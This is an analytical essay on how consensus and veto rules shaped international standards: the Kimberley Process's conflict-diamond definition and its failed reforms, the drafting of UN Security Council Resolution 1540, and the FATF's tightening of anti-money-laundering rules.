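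Each participating government appoints an authority to control exports and imports of rough diamonds. The exporting country's authority issues a certificate for each parcel before it leaves, and the parcel travels in a tamper-resistant container. The importing country's authority checks the certificate and confirms receipt to the exporting side. EU authorities may open every container or select some according to risk, and they must detain any shipment that arrives without a valid certificate or with a broken seal. The scheme no longer covers a diamond once it has been cut and polished.

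The Kimberley Process bars participants from trading rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme. A producing country that stays out loses most of its legal buyers, so it has a strong reason to join. In November 2002, 37 countries and the European Union said they were ready to take part. By 2026 the scheme had 60 participants representing 86 countries, with the EU counted as a single participant.

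The founding document lists what participants "should" do but is not a treaty, so those duties bind traders only once a government writes them into its own law. Some 80 countries had done so, according to IMPACT's *A Guide to the Kimberley Process* (2015). Only governments make decisions. The World Diamond Council, which represents the industry, and a coalition of civil society groups attend as observers, so they can argue for a change but cannot approve or block one. If the governments fail to reach consensus, the founding document only tells the chair to consult them.

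### A definition about rebels

The founding document defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds "used by rebel movements or their allies to finance conflict" that is "aimed at undermining legitimate governments". The definition excludes diamonds that a government's army sells after killing the miners who dug them up, and diamonds that help a government pay for the invasion of a neighbouring country.

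This focus on rebels came from the United Nations. In December 2000, General Assembly resolution 55/56 described conflict diamonds as those that rebel movements use "to finance their military activities", including attempts to overthrow legitimate governments. The founding document refers to that resolution and to Security Council resolutions from 1998 to 2001 on Angola, Sierra Leone and Liberia. Negotiators may have added the words "or their allies" because of Liberia, whose government had backed the rebels in Sierra Leone. The definition can therefore cover a government, but only if it helps rebels fight another government.

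An earlier draft, a Kimberley Process working document from a July 2001 meeting in Moscow, also covered diamonds "obtained under use or threat of use of coercion or military means". Because that clause did not mention rebels, it could have covered stones that a government's own soldiers seized or forced people to dig. The draft was also stricter about participants that failed to control their trade.

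| | Working document, July 2001 | Final scheme, 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict diamonds | Those that finance rebels, and those that anyone obtains by coercion or military means | Those that finance rebels or their allies in conflicts against legitimate governments |
| A participant with weak controls | Others may stop recognising its certificates for as long as a majority finds its remedies inadequate | Others may raise the matter with the chair, who opens a dialogue |
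| Persistent failure | Participants may exclude it after more than a year | No exclusion clause |
| Decisions | Consensus on substance, simple majority on procedure | Consensus |

The final text is weaker than the draft, but that does not prove dilution. Officials had prepared the draft as a framework for comment, and the governments that met in Moscow agreed only in principle on the basic elements of a scheme. The coercion clause may never have had a serious chance of adoption, and it is unclear who wanted to remove it.

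The evidence is better for the voting rule. In the reform paper *Paddles for Kimberley*, Smillie (2010), a former insider of the scheme, quotes an August 2001 draft that offered majority voting as an option when consensus failed. Negotiators could not agree on a voting procedure and settled for a vague instruction that the chair should consult. Majority voting would have made the scheme easier to enforce and amend, but they could not adopt it because they needed everyone's consent.

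Expansion cannot explain these losses, because the scheme was never a small club of strict states. The governments that met in Moscow included Russia, Zimbabwe, Angola, China and India as well as the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. According to the EU regulation, the negotiators represented "practically all international trade in rough diamonds". Any reluctant governments that weakened the scheme in 2001 and 2002 were therefore among its founders.

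### Three failed reforms

The United States chaired the scheme in 2012 and proposed a definition that would cover other armed conflict and violence, even where no rebel movement was involved, but the participants did not reach consensus.

They tried again in a three-year review that ended in New Delhi in 2019. The president of the World Diamond Council thought a new definition was very close, according to IDEX Online's *WDC Chief*, but that meeting failed too. African governments worried about their sovereignty and about bringing political conflicts into the scheme.

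Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made agreement harder. Russia mines more diamonds than any other country, and the state controls its main producer, Alrosa. A definition that covered violence by state forces would now threaten the biggest supplier in the scheme.

The next review began in 2023. In May 2025 the African Diamond Producers Association proposed wording that, according to the World Diamond Council, attracted broad support. After more than eight years of campaigning by civil society groups, governments also came close to accepting the phrase "systematic or widespread violence". The remaining dispute was about who had to commit the violence for the definition to apply, and governments could not settle it at their annual plenary meeting in Dubai in November 2025.

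| | Existing definition | African producers' text | Western governments' position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Rebel movements and their allies | Also militias, mercenaries, criminal networks, private military and security companies, and other non-state actors | All of these, and state forces |
| What is covered | Financing conflict against legitimate governments | Also armed conflict and systematic or widespread violence | The same, including when state forces are responsible |

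The African producers argued that naming state forces would infringe their sovereignty and take the scheme beyond its purpose. Feriel Zerouki, then president of the World Diamond Council, supported them. In *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With "Everybody Frustrated"* (2025), a report in the jewellery trade magazine JCK, she says that treaties do not use the term "state actors" and that the scheme should adopt the UN's term, "non-state armed groups".

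Australia, Canada, the EU, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom objected to the African text because it left out state forces. The EU insisted in a statement from its diplomatic service, *Kimberley Process* (EEAS, 2025), that proceeds from rough diamonds must never fund "conflicts of any kind". Many in the scheme believed the EU was targeting Russia in particular.

### Who blocked the change?

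The industry blamed the six objectors. Parker (2025), in *Kimberley Process fails to reach consensus on redefinition of conflict diamonds*, reports that the World Diamond Council accused a few participants of choosing "politics over people". The meeting's chair, Ahmed bin Sulayem of the United Arab Emirates, said that 30 countries, including every African country present, had endorsed the text and that a "very small minority" had blocked it.

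The objectors were a very small minority of the scheme's participants, six of 60, but they represented 32 of its 86 countries because the EU speaks for 27. They also included every G7 country except Japan, which expressed no opinion, and the United States, which did not attend.

More importantly, the industry's claim leaves out the objections to one of the two proposals. African governments, Russia and their allies refused to extend the definition to state forces, so the Western proposal had no consensus either. *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025), the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition's closing speech in Dubai, gives a fairer account: "Vetoes came from all sides".

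Still, the six did turn down a partial gain. The African text would have covered mercenaries, private military companies and criminal networks, which the existing definition covers only if they are allied with rebels. Jaff Bamenjo, who led the civil society coalition, said that leaving out abuses by governments would be a "lowering of standards". The text would have set a lower standard than he wanted, but it would still have improved on the existing definition, which stayed in force when the talks failed.

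Simple models of bargaining have trouble explaining the EU's refusal. In the eleven-state example, a state that prefers a rule of 90 accepts a rise from 40 to 50, yet the EU refused such a rise. It may have expected to get more by waiting. If Western governments had accepted the African text, African producers would have had less reason to negotiate about state forces later.

Hans Merket, a researcher and member of the civil society coalition, gave JCK a different explanation, saying that the EU would never accept a new definition while the scheme certified Russian diamonds as conflict-free. On this view, a broader definition that still passed Russian stones would have made their certificates look more respectable, so the EU did not see the African text as a partial gain. If Merket is right, the two sides were arguing about Russia as well as about how strict the definition should be.

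The old definition has stayed in place because the least ambitious governments blocked a stricter text and the most ambitious blocked a weaker one. Nearly all of these governments had taken part from the start. Of the six objectors in Dubai, only Ukraine is not listed as attending the 2001 Moscow meeting, where the European Commission represented the EU. The growth in membership therefore explains little of why the definition has not changed.

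The definition also covers less of the problem than it once did, although its wording has not changed. Ellah Muchemwa, the African producers' executive director, pointed out that there are fewer rebel movements than when the scheme began. IDEX Online's *Sunk* (2025) reports the scheme's estimate that conflict diamonds fell from 15 per cent of the market in the 1990s to 1 per cent today. But this estimate counts only diamonds that meet the definition, so it leaves out those that finance mercenaries or government forces.

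### A scheme without a chair

The Dubai meeting also failed to choose a chair for 2026. Normally the vice-chair takes over, but Thailand had withdrawn from that post. Western countries blocked Belarus because of its ties to Russia, and Israel opposed Qatar (Jeffay, 2025, *India to Chair KP, Ending Year-Long Impasse*). Zimbabwe volunteered and then withdrew. The United Arab Emirates offered to stay for a third year, but South Africa objected that the chair was supposed to rotate. The participants could not agree on a final communiqué either.

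Some of these quarrels had little to do with diamonds. When every appointment needs consensus, a government can block one to pursue a dispute with another country, and it loses almost nothing by doing so.

The participants did solve this problem, unanimously choosing India as chair through a written procedure that began on 5 December (National Jeweler, 2025). African producers had wanted one of their own as chair and, according to Diamond World's *African producing nations raise concerns about India taking over as KP chair*, expressed concern about the choice. Ghana will take over as chair in 2027.

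India held a four-day meeting in Mumbai in May 2026 on monitoring, statistics and governance. The annual plenary opened in New Delhi on 30 November with the old definition still in force. Ronnie VanderLinden, the new president of the World Diamond Council, asked governments to settle the definition that week instead of starting another three-year review. India's commerce secretary set more modest aims in his opening speech. Asianet Newsable's *India Strengthens Global Trade While Hosting Kimberley Process Event* (2026) reports that he hoped for a communiqué everyone could accept and continuity for the permanent secretariat, which the scheme had opened in Botswana in 2024.

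### Suspensions and exceptions

The scheme has a mixed record of applying its existing rules. In its early years it removed members fairly readily. During 2003, a committee of seven governments, two campaign groups and the World Diamond Council examined every participant's laws and certificates, and the scheme then dropped nine countries, including Brazil, Norway and Poland. In 2004 it removed the Republic of Congo, which exported far more diamonds than its mines and official imports could have supplied. The country returned in 2007 after a further review.

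Venezuela is the clearest case of non-enforcement. It stopped issuing certificates in 2005, but diamond mining and exports continued. Smillie writes that a review team did not visit until October 2008. A month later, Venezuela suspended itself and promised to halt production and trade for at least two years. The other participants accepted this, and mining and smuggling continued.

Zimbabwe was more important and more divisive. In 2008 its armed forces drove illegal diggers out of the Marange diamond field and killed many of them. No rebel movement was involved, so the stones did not meet the definition. Participants could only deal with Marange as a failure of export controls. They had evidence of that failure because police were finding large quantities of smuggled Zimbabwean diamonds in Dubai and India.

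In November 2009 the Kimberley Process's participants restricted exports from Marange and required a monitor to approve any shipments, but did not suspend Zimbabwe. In June 2011 the scheme's Congolese chair announced that exports could resume. Several Western governments replied that there was no consensus, and the dispute continued until November, when the participants agreed to let Marange's diamonds back into legal trade. Global Witness, a group whose investigations had helped start the campaign against conflict diamonds, left the scheme the following month in protest at its failures, including in Zimbabwe.

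The release is less clear-cut evidence of non-enforcement than Venezuela's case. The need for consensus first helped Zimbabwe avoid suspension, but once the restrictions were in place, it helped the governments that wanted to keep them. Supporters of the release could also argue that Zimbabwe had improved its export controls, which were all that the scheme's rules required. Those rules did not let participants hold back diamonds on the ground that the army had killed people to control the field.

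The same gap protected Russia. In 2022 Ukraine and several Western governments asked to discuss Russian diamonds at a meeting in Botswana, but Russia and its supporters kept the subject off the agenda. After the 2025 meeting in Dubai, the EU complained that it still could not raise the matter. Russia, the Central African Republic and Mali have argued that the war in Ukraine lies outside the scheme's mandate, according to The Northern Miner's *Kimberley Process stalls again on conflict diamonds* (2025). They have a case under the existing definition, since the Russian government is not a rebel movement. The refusal to discuss Russia is therefore better evidence that the standard has stopped changing than that members have failed to enforce it.

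The scheme's participants can act by consensus, as they did with the Central African Republic. They suspended the country in 2013, after rebels seized power, and banned its exports of rough diamonds. In November 2024 they lifted the ban and readmitted the country (Kimberley Process, 2024).

However, the scheme's founders had this kind of case in mind, with rebels fighting over a country that mined diamonds. The country was also a small producer, so other participants could exclude it with little harm to themselves. The ban also did not work well. The civil society coalition, which supported lifting it, says that without other measures the ban fueled smuggling and violence.

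Weak inspection makes other breaches harder to detect. A review team can visit a country only with its government's consent. According to the coalition, some participants have gone 10 to 15 years without a visit, and others do not submit their annual reports.

### Sanctions outside the scheme

Western governments could not act against Russia within the scheme, so they acted outside it. In December 2023 the G7 announced restrictions on Russian diamonds. Its members banned direct imports from 1 January 2024, and in March they began extending the ban to Russian stones cut and polished in other countries.

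The restrictions on polished diamonds apply to a part of the trade that the scheme does not cover. They are difficult to enforce because Kimberley certificates do not stay with stones through cutting, and one certified parcel can contain stones from several countries. Importers therefore need other evidence of where a diamond came from.

Russia could not veto these measures, because the G7 needed only its own members' agreement to close their markets. But Russia can still sell elsewhere. India's commerce secretary says his country cuts and polishes more than 90 per cent of the world's diamonds and accounts for 12 per cent of consumer demand for natural ones.

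The sanctions also made agreement within the scheme harder. In Dubai the African producers accused Western governments of bypassing it.

### Voting when consensus fails

Smillie proposed in 2010 that participants continue to seek consensus but vote if they could not reach it. A simple majority of those voting would be enough for most decisions. Admitting, removing or suspending a member would require 75 per cent, as would other measures against a participant that broke the rules. He thought the existing rule allowed "a handful of intransigent participants" to block solutions.

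His rule would probably have produced a new definition in Dubai. If only the 30 supporters of the African text and its six objectors had voted, the text would have passed with 83 per cent of the vote. The governments that wanted the strictest definition would have been outvoted, and the new definition would still have left out state forces.

A three-quarters majority rule would have been less help in punishing a powerful member. If all 60 participants had voted on suspending Russia, the motion would have needed 45 votes, so 16 participants could have blocked it. Russia would probably have found enough allies, given that 30 countries had just endorsed a text that left out state forces.

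The main argument for keeping consensus is that it keeps the large producers and trading centres in the scheme. Smillie himself accepted that consensus had been essential at the beginning, and it still matters because no treaty binds the members and outvoted governments might leave. The EU estimates that Russia produces about a third of the world's rough diamonds, and India's commerce secretary estimates that the African association's members produce about 60 per cent. These approximate figures suggest that countries whose governments oppose extending the definition to state forces produce around nine-tenths of the total. If Western governments somehow outvoted them and they left together, the scheme would control little of the trade.

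A small producer could not make the same threat, since it would lose most of its legal buyers by leaving. Voting might therefore help the scheme discipline a country like Venezuela without giving it much more power over Russia. But the founding document can change only by consensus, so any government that wants to keep its veto can block Smillie's proposal.

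## What did Security Council Resolution 1540 lose and gain in drafting?

In April 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 ordered every UN member to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and smugglers. Most governments could not veto this binding decision or escape it by leaving, as participants in the Kimberley Process can with its rules. During drafting, the sponsors dropped a call to intercept suspicious shipments. They also turned an appeal not to help such groups into a binding ban, and gave the committee that follows up the resolution more time. China, a permanent member, had the call to intercept shipments removed before the ten elected members formally received the text. The case is therefore good evidence that a veto can weaken a standard, but it gives little support to the idea that consulting more states weakens it.

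### The duties and the vote

The resolution is about non-state actors, meaning people or organisations not acting under the lawful authority of any state. Governments must not support their attempts to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the missiles to deliver them, and must pass and enforce laws against such attempts. They must also account for and guard related materials, police their borders and control exports. The resolution requires "appropriate" and "effective" laws and controls but defines neither word, as the full text in the United Nations' *Security Council Decides All States Shall Act to Prevent Proliferation* (2004) shows.

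The Council adopted the resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose sanctions or authorise force in response to threats to peace. The resolution needed nine of the fifteen votes and no veto, and it passed by 15 to 0 on 28 April 2004, according to the meeting record, the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004). Its sponsors were France, the Philippines, Romania, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States.

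### Seven months of drafting

President George W. Bush proposed the resolution to the General Assembly in September 2003. Arms Control Today's *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution on Denying Terrorists WMD* reports that the US government spent nearly three months writing its proposal, another three persuading the other permanent members, and a final month winning over the rest of the Council. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, dates the first draft among the five permanent members to October and says new versions appeared as often as every three or four days.

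The five permanent members strengthened the text by extending its use of Chapter VII and weakened it by removing a call to interdict shipments. Between 16 and 19 December, the drafters invoked Chapter VII in the paragraphs on national laws and domestic controls, and by January they had extended it to every paragraph in which the Council decides or asks for something. The December drafts also called on states "to cooperate to prevent, and if necessary interdict, shipments" that would help spread these weapons, which could mean boarding a ship and seizing its cargo. The word "interdict" was still in the text in February but not in the draft that the United States formally submitted on 24 March. Negroponte (2004), then US ambassador, explained in *US introduces Draft Resolution on Non-Proliferation into the UN Security Council* that the aim was to close a gap in existing treaties, which bind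 states but not terrorists.

The elected members then joined the negotiations, and the sponsors explained the draft to governments outside the Council. They circulated a revised version on 15 April. Six countries without a seat on the Council (Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland) asked for a public debate, which the Council held on 22 April. More than a quarter of the UN's 191 members asked to speak, according to the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), the record of the morning session. The sponsors made more changes in the six days before the vote.

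| Subject | Draft of 24 March | Adopted text | Who wanted a change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interdiction | Already gone; states should take "cooperative action" against trafficking | Same | China, before March | Weaker than the December drafts |
| Help for non-state actors | The Council "calls upon" states to give none | The Council "decides" that they shall give none | Unclear | Stricter |
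| National laws | States must adopt effective laws | They do so "in accordance with their national procedures" | Brazil, among others | Clarified |
| Definitions | Footnote on means of delivery, non-state actors and related materials | Footnote kept | Pakistan, India, the Non-Aligned Movement and others | None |
| Disarmament | No mention | Two references in the preamble | Germany, Algeria and many others | Wider, but no new duty |
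| Existing treaty rights | The resolution does not alter them | Same | The sponsors had already included this | None |
| Promoting treaties | All states should promote universal adoption of non-proliferation treaties | States should promote those they have joined | Pakistan | Weaker |
| Past conduct | Nothing specific | The preamble refers to action "henceforth" | Pakistan | Clarified, in Pakistan's favour |
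| Committee | Up to six months; national reports due in 90 days | Up to two years; first reports due in six months | Germany, the United Kingdom, Spain, Chile and others | Longer oversight, later reports |
| Enforcement | Chapter VII covers everything; the Council may take further decisions | Same | Pakistan opposed Chapter VII; Brazil and Algeria wanted to limit it | None |

### Why "interdict" disappeared

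Datan writes that China was the last of the five permanent members to agree to the draft, and only after the word "interdict" was deleted. China's ambassador confirmed in the public debate that his delegation had requested the deletion. When a reporter asked Negroponte whether the United States had dropped the word in exchange for China's support, he called for other questions. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Nonproliferation Resolution Advances at UN* attributes China's resistance to doubts about whether it was legal to intercept ships on suspicion.

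This is a fairly clear case by the test for dilution, because an earlier text existed, China is known to have objected to it, and China's veto gave the objection weight. But the group had not grown before China objected. The formal talks still involved only the five permanent members, although early drafts were already circulating outside. Any club that wants the Council to impose its rules on all states, whether for weapons or frontier AI, must first satisfy these five governments.

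The sponsors probably lost less from the deletion than it seems. The December clause asked states to interdict shipments only as far as their own laws and international law allowed, so it would not have created a new right to board foreign ships. It would mainly have given the Council's backing to interdictions that several governments were already carrying out.

Governments in the Proliferation Security Initiative, a partnership that President George W. Bush had announced in Poland in May 2003, shared intelligence, tracked suspect cargo, held joint military exercises and were prepared to search ships and planes. Eleven governments published its principles that September, and fourteen were taking part by the time the Security Council voted. Bush credited such work with stopping the BBC China, a German-owned ship taking Libya centrifuge parts for enriching uranium. Five of the Council's fifteen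 members belonged to the partnership: France, Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The United States could therefore concede the word and still carry on the practice. Negroponte told reporters that nothing in the resolution would stop the partnership from continuing. After the vote, his deputy, James Cunningham, invited all states to join it and cited the resolution's call for cooperative action in urging them to "stop, impede, intercept and otherwise prevent" trafficking. Cuba had warned in the public debate that the text was vague enough for some states to claim the Council's approval for intercepting ships and aircraft.

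The vague wording suited both sides, since China could vote for a text without the word "interdict" and the United States could still interpret it as covering interception. But the partnership's members had to rely on their existing legal powers, and they could not cite an explicit Council request when asking a reluctant government for help.

### Fifteen states as lawmakers

Much of the public debate was about whether the Council should be writing such rules at all. States normally take on general duties by negotiating a treaty and choosing whether to join. With Resolution 1540, the Council's fifteen members were imposing permanent duties on all 191 UN member states, as the Council had done once before, in a 2001 resolution on terrorism.

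Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, argued that existing treaties already covered most of the danger and that states could improve them through negotiation. He thought terrorists were much less likely to acquire nuclear weapons than chemical or biological ones, and that the threat was not imminent enough to justify action under Chapter VII. He also objected to giving the Council oversight of nuclear weapons when five of its members had them and could veto any action against themselves. Pakistan had its own interest, since it had nuclear weapons and had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

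India, also outside the NPT, accepted that the threat was urgent. In the two previous years, it had led non-binding General Assembly resolutions on keeping these weapons from terrorists, which the Assembly adopted by consensus. But India feared that binding laws from the Council would upset the balance of power between the two bodies, and asked who would "monitor the monitors". It added that it would not accept outside rules on matters that belonged to its parliament.

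Other governments went further. Indonesia maintained that states could take on legal duties only voluntarily, and Iran argued that the Charter gave the Council no authority to act as a global legislature. The United Nations' *Concerns over Draft's Implications Balanced by Widespread Agreement with Intent*, a summary of the whole debate, reports Nepal's complaint that the Council was tempted to play "world legislature, world administration and world court bundled into one". Malaysia was milder. Speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, it supported the aim but wanted clearer definitions, no reference to Chapter VII and eventually a negotiated treaty.

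The sponsors could reasonably reply that under Article 25 of the Charter, every UN member has agreed to carry out the Council's decisions, and that the Charter makes the Council responsible for dealing with threats to peace. That leaves open how far the Council may go in treating a general danger as such a threat. Several governments with doubts, including Algeria and Switzerland, were willing to accept the resolution as an exception. Singapore said that it would have preferred a treaty, but that negotiating one could take years.

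The Philippines, which later sponsored the resolution, pointed out that it had no such weapons but would have to pass the same laws as countries that did. "Those who are bound should be heard," its ambassador, Lauro Baja, told the Council. He thought governments would be more likely to apply the rules if they felt the rules were partly their own. This is an argument for consulting states, not for giving each of them a veto. Indonesia complained that the five permanent members had taken months over the draft and that other governments also needed time to study it.

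### Correction or dilution?

When the people who must apply a rule find mistakes in it, the changes they ask for may improve it. Someone who cared only about keeping weapons from terrorists would probably have welcomed the committee's new, longer timetable. Under the March draft, governments had three months to report and the committee would close after six, which left it about three months to study reports from up to 191 countries. Canada called such a deadline impractical, and Germany, Spain and even the United Kingdom, one of the draft's main authors, also wanted more time. The change went against the wishes of Pakistan, the most reluctant member of the Council, which had argued that the committee was unnecessary.

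The longer term did not make the committee powerful. According to the French ambassador, it would take all its decisions unanimously, so any Council member could keep it from criticising a government. He presented this rule, which the sponsors had chosen themselves, as a guarantee for states, but it could also lead to non-enforcement.

The ban on helping non-state actors became stricter after the draft reached the full Council. Akram told the Council that only the paragraphs beginning with "decides" created legal duties. On that reading, the March draft would have required governments to outlaw other people's support for terrorists seeking these weapons, but only urged governments not to give such support themselves. The final text makes both duties binding. It is unclear who asked for the change, so we cannot attribute it to the wider consultation, though the consultation evidently did not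 prevent it.

Some outsiders also asked for a more demanding or precise text. South Africa wanted a list of controlled items, because hospitals, universities and laboratories would otherwise not know what the rules covered. Israel wanted the definition of related materials to include services. Iran pointed out that the definition of means of delivery left out fighter aircraft. The sponsors accepted none of these suggestions. The resolution's loosest words, "appropriate" and "effective", were already in the draft that the five permanent members approved in March, so the later consultation did not introduce them.

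Disarmament is harder to classify as a loss or a gain. Many governments without nuclear weapons saw disarmament and non-proliferation as two halves of one bargain, and they noticed that the five nuclear powers' draft mentioned only non-proliferation. Germany argued that fewer weapons would be easier to keep safe. Spain feared that too many references to disarmament would dilute the resolution's aim, and the United Kingdom feared deadlock. The sponsors added two references to the preamble, which created no new duty. This was less than Germany, Algeria or Chile wanted, but it did not weaken anything in the March draft.

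Datan suspects that the sponsors deliberately left disarmament out of the early drafts, expecting to concede it later. If so, the March draft was partly a bargaining position, and comparing it with the final text exaggerates how much the other states achieved. Such comparisons can also exaggerate what was lost, since negotiators sometimes include demands that they expect to drop.

Pakistan's main amendment is the best example of dilution after March. The earlier draft asked every state to promote universal adoption of the non-proliferation treaties, which put some pressure on Pakistan to join the NPT. The final text asks each state to promote only the treaties it has joined. The European Union had argued publicly for the broader request, and the narrower version did no more to keep weapons from terrorists. But the loss was small, because the clause was only a request and the binding duties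 applied to Pakistan whether or not it joined the NPT.

The word "henceforth" also protected Pakistan. Earlier that year, a nuclear smuggling network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, the father of Pakistan's bomb, had been exposed. Arms Control Today reports that Pakistan wanted to shield itself from further pressure over the affair. The sponsors gave up little legally, since a requirement to pass new laws applies to the future anyway, but they gave Pakistan a better argument for treating the matter as closed.

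The sponsors offered assurances about enforcement instead of changing the text. In March, an official at the US mission told Arms Control Today that a government that ignored the resolution might face threats of sanctions or military force. In April, the United Kingdom told the Council that any enforcement would need a new decision. This reassured some governments without weakening the text, which remained under Chapter VII.

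### The value of six extra votes

The sponsors probably had enough support to pass the resolution without Pakistan. The five permanent members had agreed on the March draft, so the resolution needed four more votes. Spain, Romania and Germany backed the initiative in the public debate, and Angola and the Philippines also spoke favourably, although some of them still wanted changes. Spain told the Council that consensus was preferable "although not necessarily" required.

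The resolution would have bound Pakistan with only nine of the Council's fifteen votes. But the Council relied on Pakistan to write its own export laws and guard its own laboratories, and after the Khan affair few countries mattered more to the resolution's purpose. Pakistan was therefore close to being a pivotal state, and the sponsors had a reason to satisfy it even though it had no veto. In return, Pakistan voted for the resolution, publicly accepted that the main paragraphs were binding and promised to report within six months. In the same speech, Akram said that Pakistan would not accept any inspection of its nuclear facilities.

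The sponsors made only small concessions because they wanted unanimity but did not need it. Brazil had circulated an alternative approach on 8 April and amendments on 20 April, and complained that the draft included few of its ideas. It voted in favour even though it still thought it unnecessary to put the whole resolution under Chapter VII. Algeria, Chile and Germany also voted for a text that left out things they had asked for. If each of these countries had held a veto, the sponsors would have had to choose between larger concessions and no resolution. US officials also wanted to finish before Pakistan took over the Council's presidency in May, which limited how long the sponsors were willing to negotiate.

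It is difficult to tell how much the unanimous vote helped afterwards, because there is no version passed with only nine votes to compare it with. A year later, Datan found participation in the reporting "rather positive" and noted that some governments had begun to consider their export controls for the first time. But the reports are governments' own accounts of what they are doing, and are weaker evidence that they are enforcing their laws. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* records that the Council extended the committee for another two years in 2006. At a debate in February 2007, several countries said that small states found the reports difficult to produce. Indonesia and Cuba, neither of which had a vote in 2004, were still questioning the resolution's legitimacy.

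## How did the Financial Action Task Force keep tightening rules that some 200 jurisdictions apply?

The UN Charter gave the Security Council the power to bind every UN member to Resolution 1540. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has no such power, yet more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. About 40 members write those rules by consensus. They have mostly made them stricter since 1990, although several recent changes relaxed them. The FATF is therefore good evidence that a standard can spread to nearly every country and still become more demanding, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if every country had a veto, because most of the jurisdictions that apply the rules have never had one.

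### Two circles

The G7 governments created the FATF at their Paris summit in July 1989, when they were mainly worried about drug money passing through banks. It began with 16 members. By 2012 it had 34 states, the European Union and the Gulf Cooperation Council, according to *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)* (Oxford Public International Law, 2015). In its annual report for 2018–19, the FATF counted 36 countries and two regional organisations after Israel and Saudi Arabia joined. Indonesia followed in 2023.

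Under the *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019), these members meet in a plenary at least three times a year, where they adopt standards and decide who may join. All of these decisions need consensus.

The outer circle consists mostly of governments that belong only to one of the FATF's regional bodies, such as those for the Caribbean or West Africa. A regional body must endorse the recommendations "as determined by the FATF", which appears to cover future versions as well as the current one, and must evaluate its own members against them. Its delegates can attend even the plenary's closed sessions and help develop standards in working groups. Because the plenary consists only of full members, however, a Caribbean government outside the FATF can argue against a proposed rule but cannot block it, and the outer circle can grow without adding vetoes.

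The FATF does this without a treaty. De Vido notes that its recommendations are not binding, but that its system for checking compliance has had concrete effects on members' laws. The FATF publishes its evaluations and can put a country with serious weaknesses on its grey list, which foreign banks notice. Members have also strengthened their commitment, from "endorse and implement" the recommendations in the 2012 mandate to "endorse and fully implement" them in the 2019 mandate.

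### Revisions from 1990 to 2026

| Year | Example of a new or changed duty | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Banks must identify their customers and may not keep anonymous accounts | First standard |
| 1996 | Banks must report suspicious money; countries could previously make this optional | Stricter |
| 2001 | Countries must freeze terrorists' assets without delay | Broader |
| 2012 | Countries must freeze the assets of those the Security Council lists for spreading weapons of mass destruction | Broader |
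| 2018 | Countries must license or register firms that deal in virtual assets, such as cryptocurrencies | Broader |
| 2019 | Those firms must pass on details of who is sending and receiving a transfer | Stricter |
| 2022 | Countries must ban new bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificate | Stricter |
| 2023 | Trustees must hold information on the people behind a trust if they live in the country or run the trust there | Broader |
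| February 2025 | Countries must allow and encourage simpler checks where risks are low | More lenient |
| June 2025 | Standard details about the sender must accompany cross-border payments between individuals above 1,000 dollars or euros | Stricter |
| June 2026 | Financial sanctions must leave room for humanitarian aid | More lenient |

In June 2019, the members adopted a rule on virtual-asset transfers even though cryptocurrency firms complained that they had no common system for sending each other the details it required. According to *Financial Action Task Force publishes outcomes*, the law firm A&O Shearman's summary of the February 2019 plenary, members had finished the rest of their detailed rules for virtual assets but held this one back for public consultation.

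Evaluations have become more demanding too. Assessors once concentrated on whether a country had the right laws, but under a method adopted in 2013 they also rate eleven outcomes to judge whether those laws work. In the current round, a country that falls short receives a list of priority reforms to complete within three years.

Any member could have stopped these changes, since the existing rules stay in force until the plenary agrees on new ones. It is not certain why none did. One likely reason is that criminals move money to wherever checks are weakest, so each member gains when the others tighten theirs. Some members had also already imposed similar duties on their own banks, and a global rule imposed the same costs on foreign competitors. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a government would also have found it hard to defend blocking rules on terrorist money.

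### Where the rules became softer

Company ownership provides the best evidence that members may have settled for weaker standards. Criminals can hide behind a company unless the authorities know its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. Ministers admitted in the 2019 mandate that few countries had fully shown that their authorities could get accurate ownership information on time.

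Transparency campaigners wanted every country to keep a central register of beneficial owners. The 2022 revision was stricter than the old rule, but it lets countries replace the register with another mechanism if it gives the authorities equally efficient access. FATF's public summaries of its plenaries list what members agreed but not who objected, so it is unclear whether the campaigners' proposal had a serious chance and whether the need for consensus defeated it. Governments in the outer circle could not have vetoed it.

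The 2025 change on low-risk customers is clearly more lenient, although FATF (2026) describes it as a "strengthening" of the recommendation. It was meant to promote financial inclusion, or access to banking for people who often lack the usual documents. If banks refuse these customers, more of their money stays in cash, which is harder to trace. The concession may therefore have improved the rule, as with the longer reporting timetable in Resolution 1540. The humanitarian exemption of 2026 is also hard to attribute to reluctant FATF members, since it copied exemptions that the Security Council had already adopted.

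Members may also be relaxing how they apply the rules. In October 2026 they agreed to introduce "tailored assessments" for countries with little administrative capacity, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats*. They also planned a policy statement to support a "reinterpretation" of how governments and banks match their checks to the risk. Both changes could direct effort towards the worst dangers, or they could excuse weak controls while the text of the standard stays the same.

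### Who can change a country's rating?

The members also need consensus to judge whether a country follows the rules, but here the procedure limits what an objector can do. In a mutual evaluation, experts supplied by other governments examine a country's laws and how well they work. FATF (2022) published the procedures for the current round before it began. Under them, assessors spend about 13 to 16 working days in the country, then have at least 27 weeks to complete the report before it reaches the plenary.

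The assessed country comments on two drafts of the report. Outside reviewers check the second draft for quality and consistency, but they cannot change it. The assessors decide which comments to accept, and if they will not change their views, they should tell the country why. Members then discuss the main disputed issues, usually five and never more than seven. The plenary may direct changes to the report only "if there is a consensus in Plenary to do so".

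This default favors the assessors. Suppose they give a country a low rating for prosecuting money launderers, and its allies propose raising it to moderate. If one other delegation objects, there is no consensus and the low rating stays. The country cannot change its rating by objecting. But the default also protects ratings that are too generous, because a single ally could stop the plenary from lowering them.

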